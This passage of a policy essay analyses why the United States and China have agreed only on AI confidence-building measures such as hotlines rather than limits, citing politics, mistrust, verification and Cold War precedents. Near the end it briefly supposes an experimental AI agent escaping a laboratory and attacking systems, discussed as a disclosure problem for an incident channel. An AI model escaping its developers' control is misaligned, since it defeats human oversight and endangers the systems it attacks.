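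But the AI lead may not be the main obstacle to agreement in general, since American politics can delay an agreement even when the lead isn't at stake. The memorandum on military accidents concerns crisis communications and would give away no AI, yet it remains unfinished. The South China Morning Post reported that progress was slow because of differing views within the US administration.

Trump's team also objects to international rules on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Officials with these views would probably oppose a treaty even if China were years behind. Other Americans disagree. Bessent has favoured modest, voluntary safeguards, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.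 A different government with the same lead might negotiate very differently.

Money matters too, as Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests, but it doesn't help much to explain why the governments agreed on so little, because a commercial motive can explain both support for a slowdown and opposition to one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, though their companies compete with his, and *China Daily* explained their support as a commercial strategy as well.

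Mistrust is a more convincing explanation, but it is hard to separate from the American lead. Chinese critics distrust American proposals largely because the United States uses its advantage in chips to hold China back. That grievance would be smaller if the two countries were equal, though their dispute over Taiwan would remain. Americans worry that China would cheat on an agreement, and they would worry less if cheating could not put China ahead.

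The difficulty of verifying limits on AI explains why the two countries have made promises that don't require inspections. Each can promise to keep a human involved in military decisions without letting inspectors in, even though neither can verify that the other does so. This difficulty explains less well why they have not discussed a cap on large training runs, since outsiders could check such a cap reasonably well. As far as the public record shows, the talks never got far enough for inspection to become the obstacle.

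Biden and Trump both ended up with promises about human control and no limits on AI itself, even though Biden's team was more willing to regulate AI and the estimated size of America's lead varied a good deal over the period. Two presidents are too few to prove much, but the exact size of the lead does not seem to have been decisive. America's lead probably made limits less likely, but mistrust and American politics might have prevented them even without it.

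### Why a hotline is easier to agree than a limit

All the agreements the United States and China have made on AI so far are closer to confidence-building measures than to arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence policy, notes that the September agreement would not slow either country's progress or change the balance between them, and that it has no means of verification or enforcement.

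The United States and China can agree on a hotline because it burdens both sides about equally. A cap on computing power takes more from the country with more data centres, so the two sides have to argue about who is ahead and what compensation would be fair. A hotline can also be useful to enemies who expect each other to cheat, because neither wants to start a war by mistake. War on the Rocks gives an example from the American campaign against Iran in the spring of 2026, when a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

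The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules for avoiding incidents at sea, and in 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks. The centres' work expanded to cyber incidents in 2013. Three years later President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

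These measures survived long periods of hostility, but a government can easily abandon them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, with diplomats counting meetings as progress.

An AI incident channel requires the two countries to disclose more than a telephone line does. A report that an experimental agent has escaped from a laboratory may reveal what the agent can do, how the company tests it and where its security failed. The country that leads in AI has more to lose from such a report because its rival can learn more from it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two countries protect sensitive information. They could limit a report to what the other side needs to defend itself,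 such as which systems the agent attacked and how to block it, and leave out how the company built the agent.

The country where the incident happened may still prefer to say nothing. Schaefer thinks a major AI accident in China would probably lead Beijing to withhold information, as it did with COVID-19. An American company with a valuable unreleased model would also have reasons not to report an incident to the US government, and without a report the government couldn't pass on a warning.
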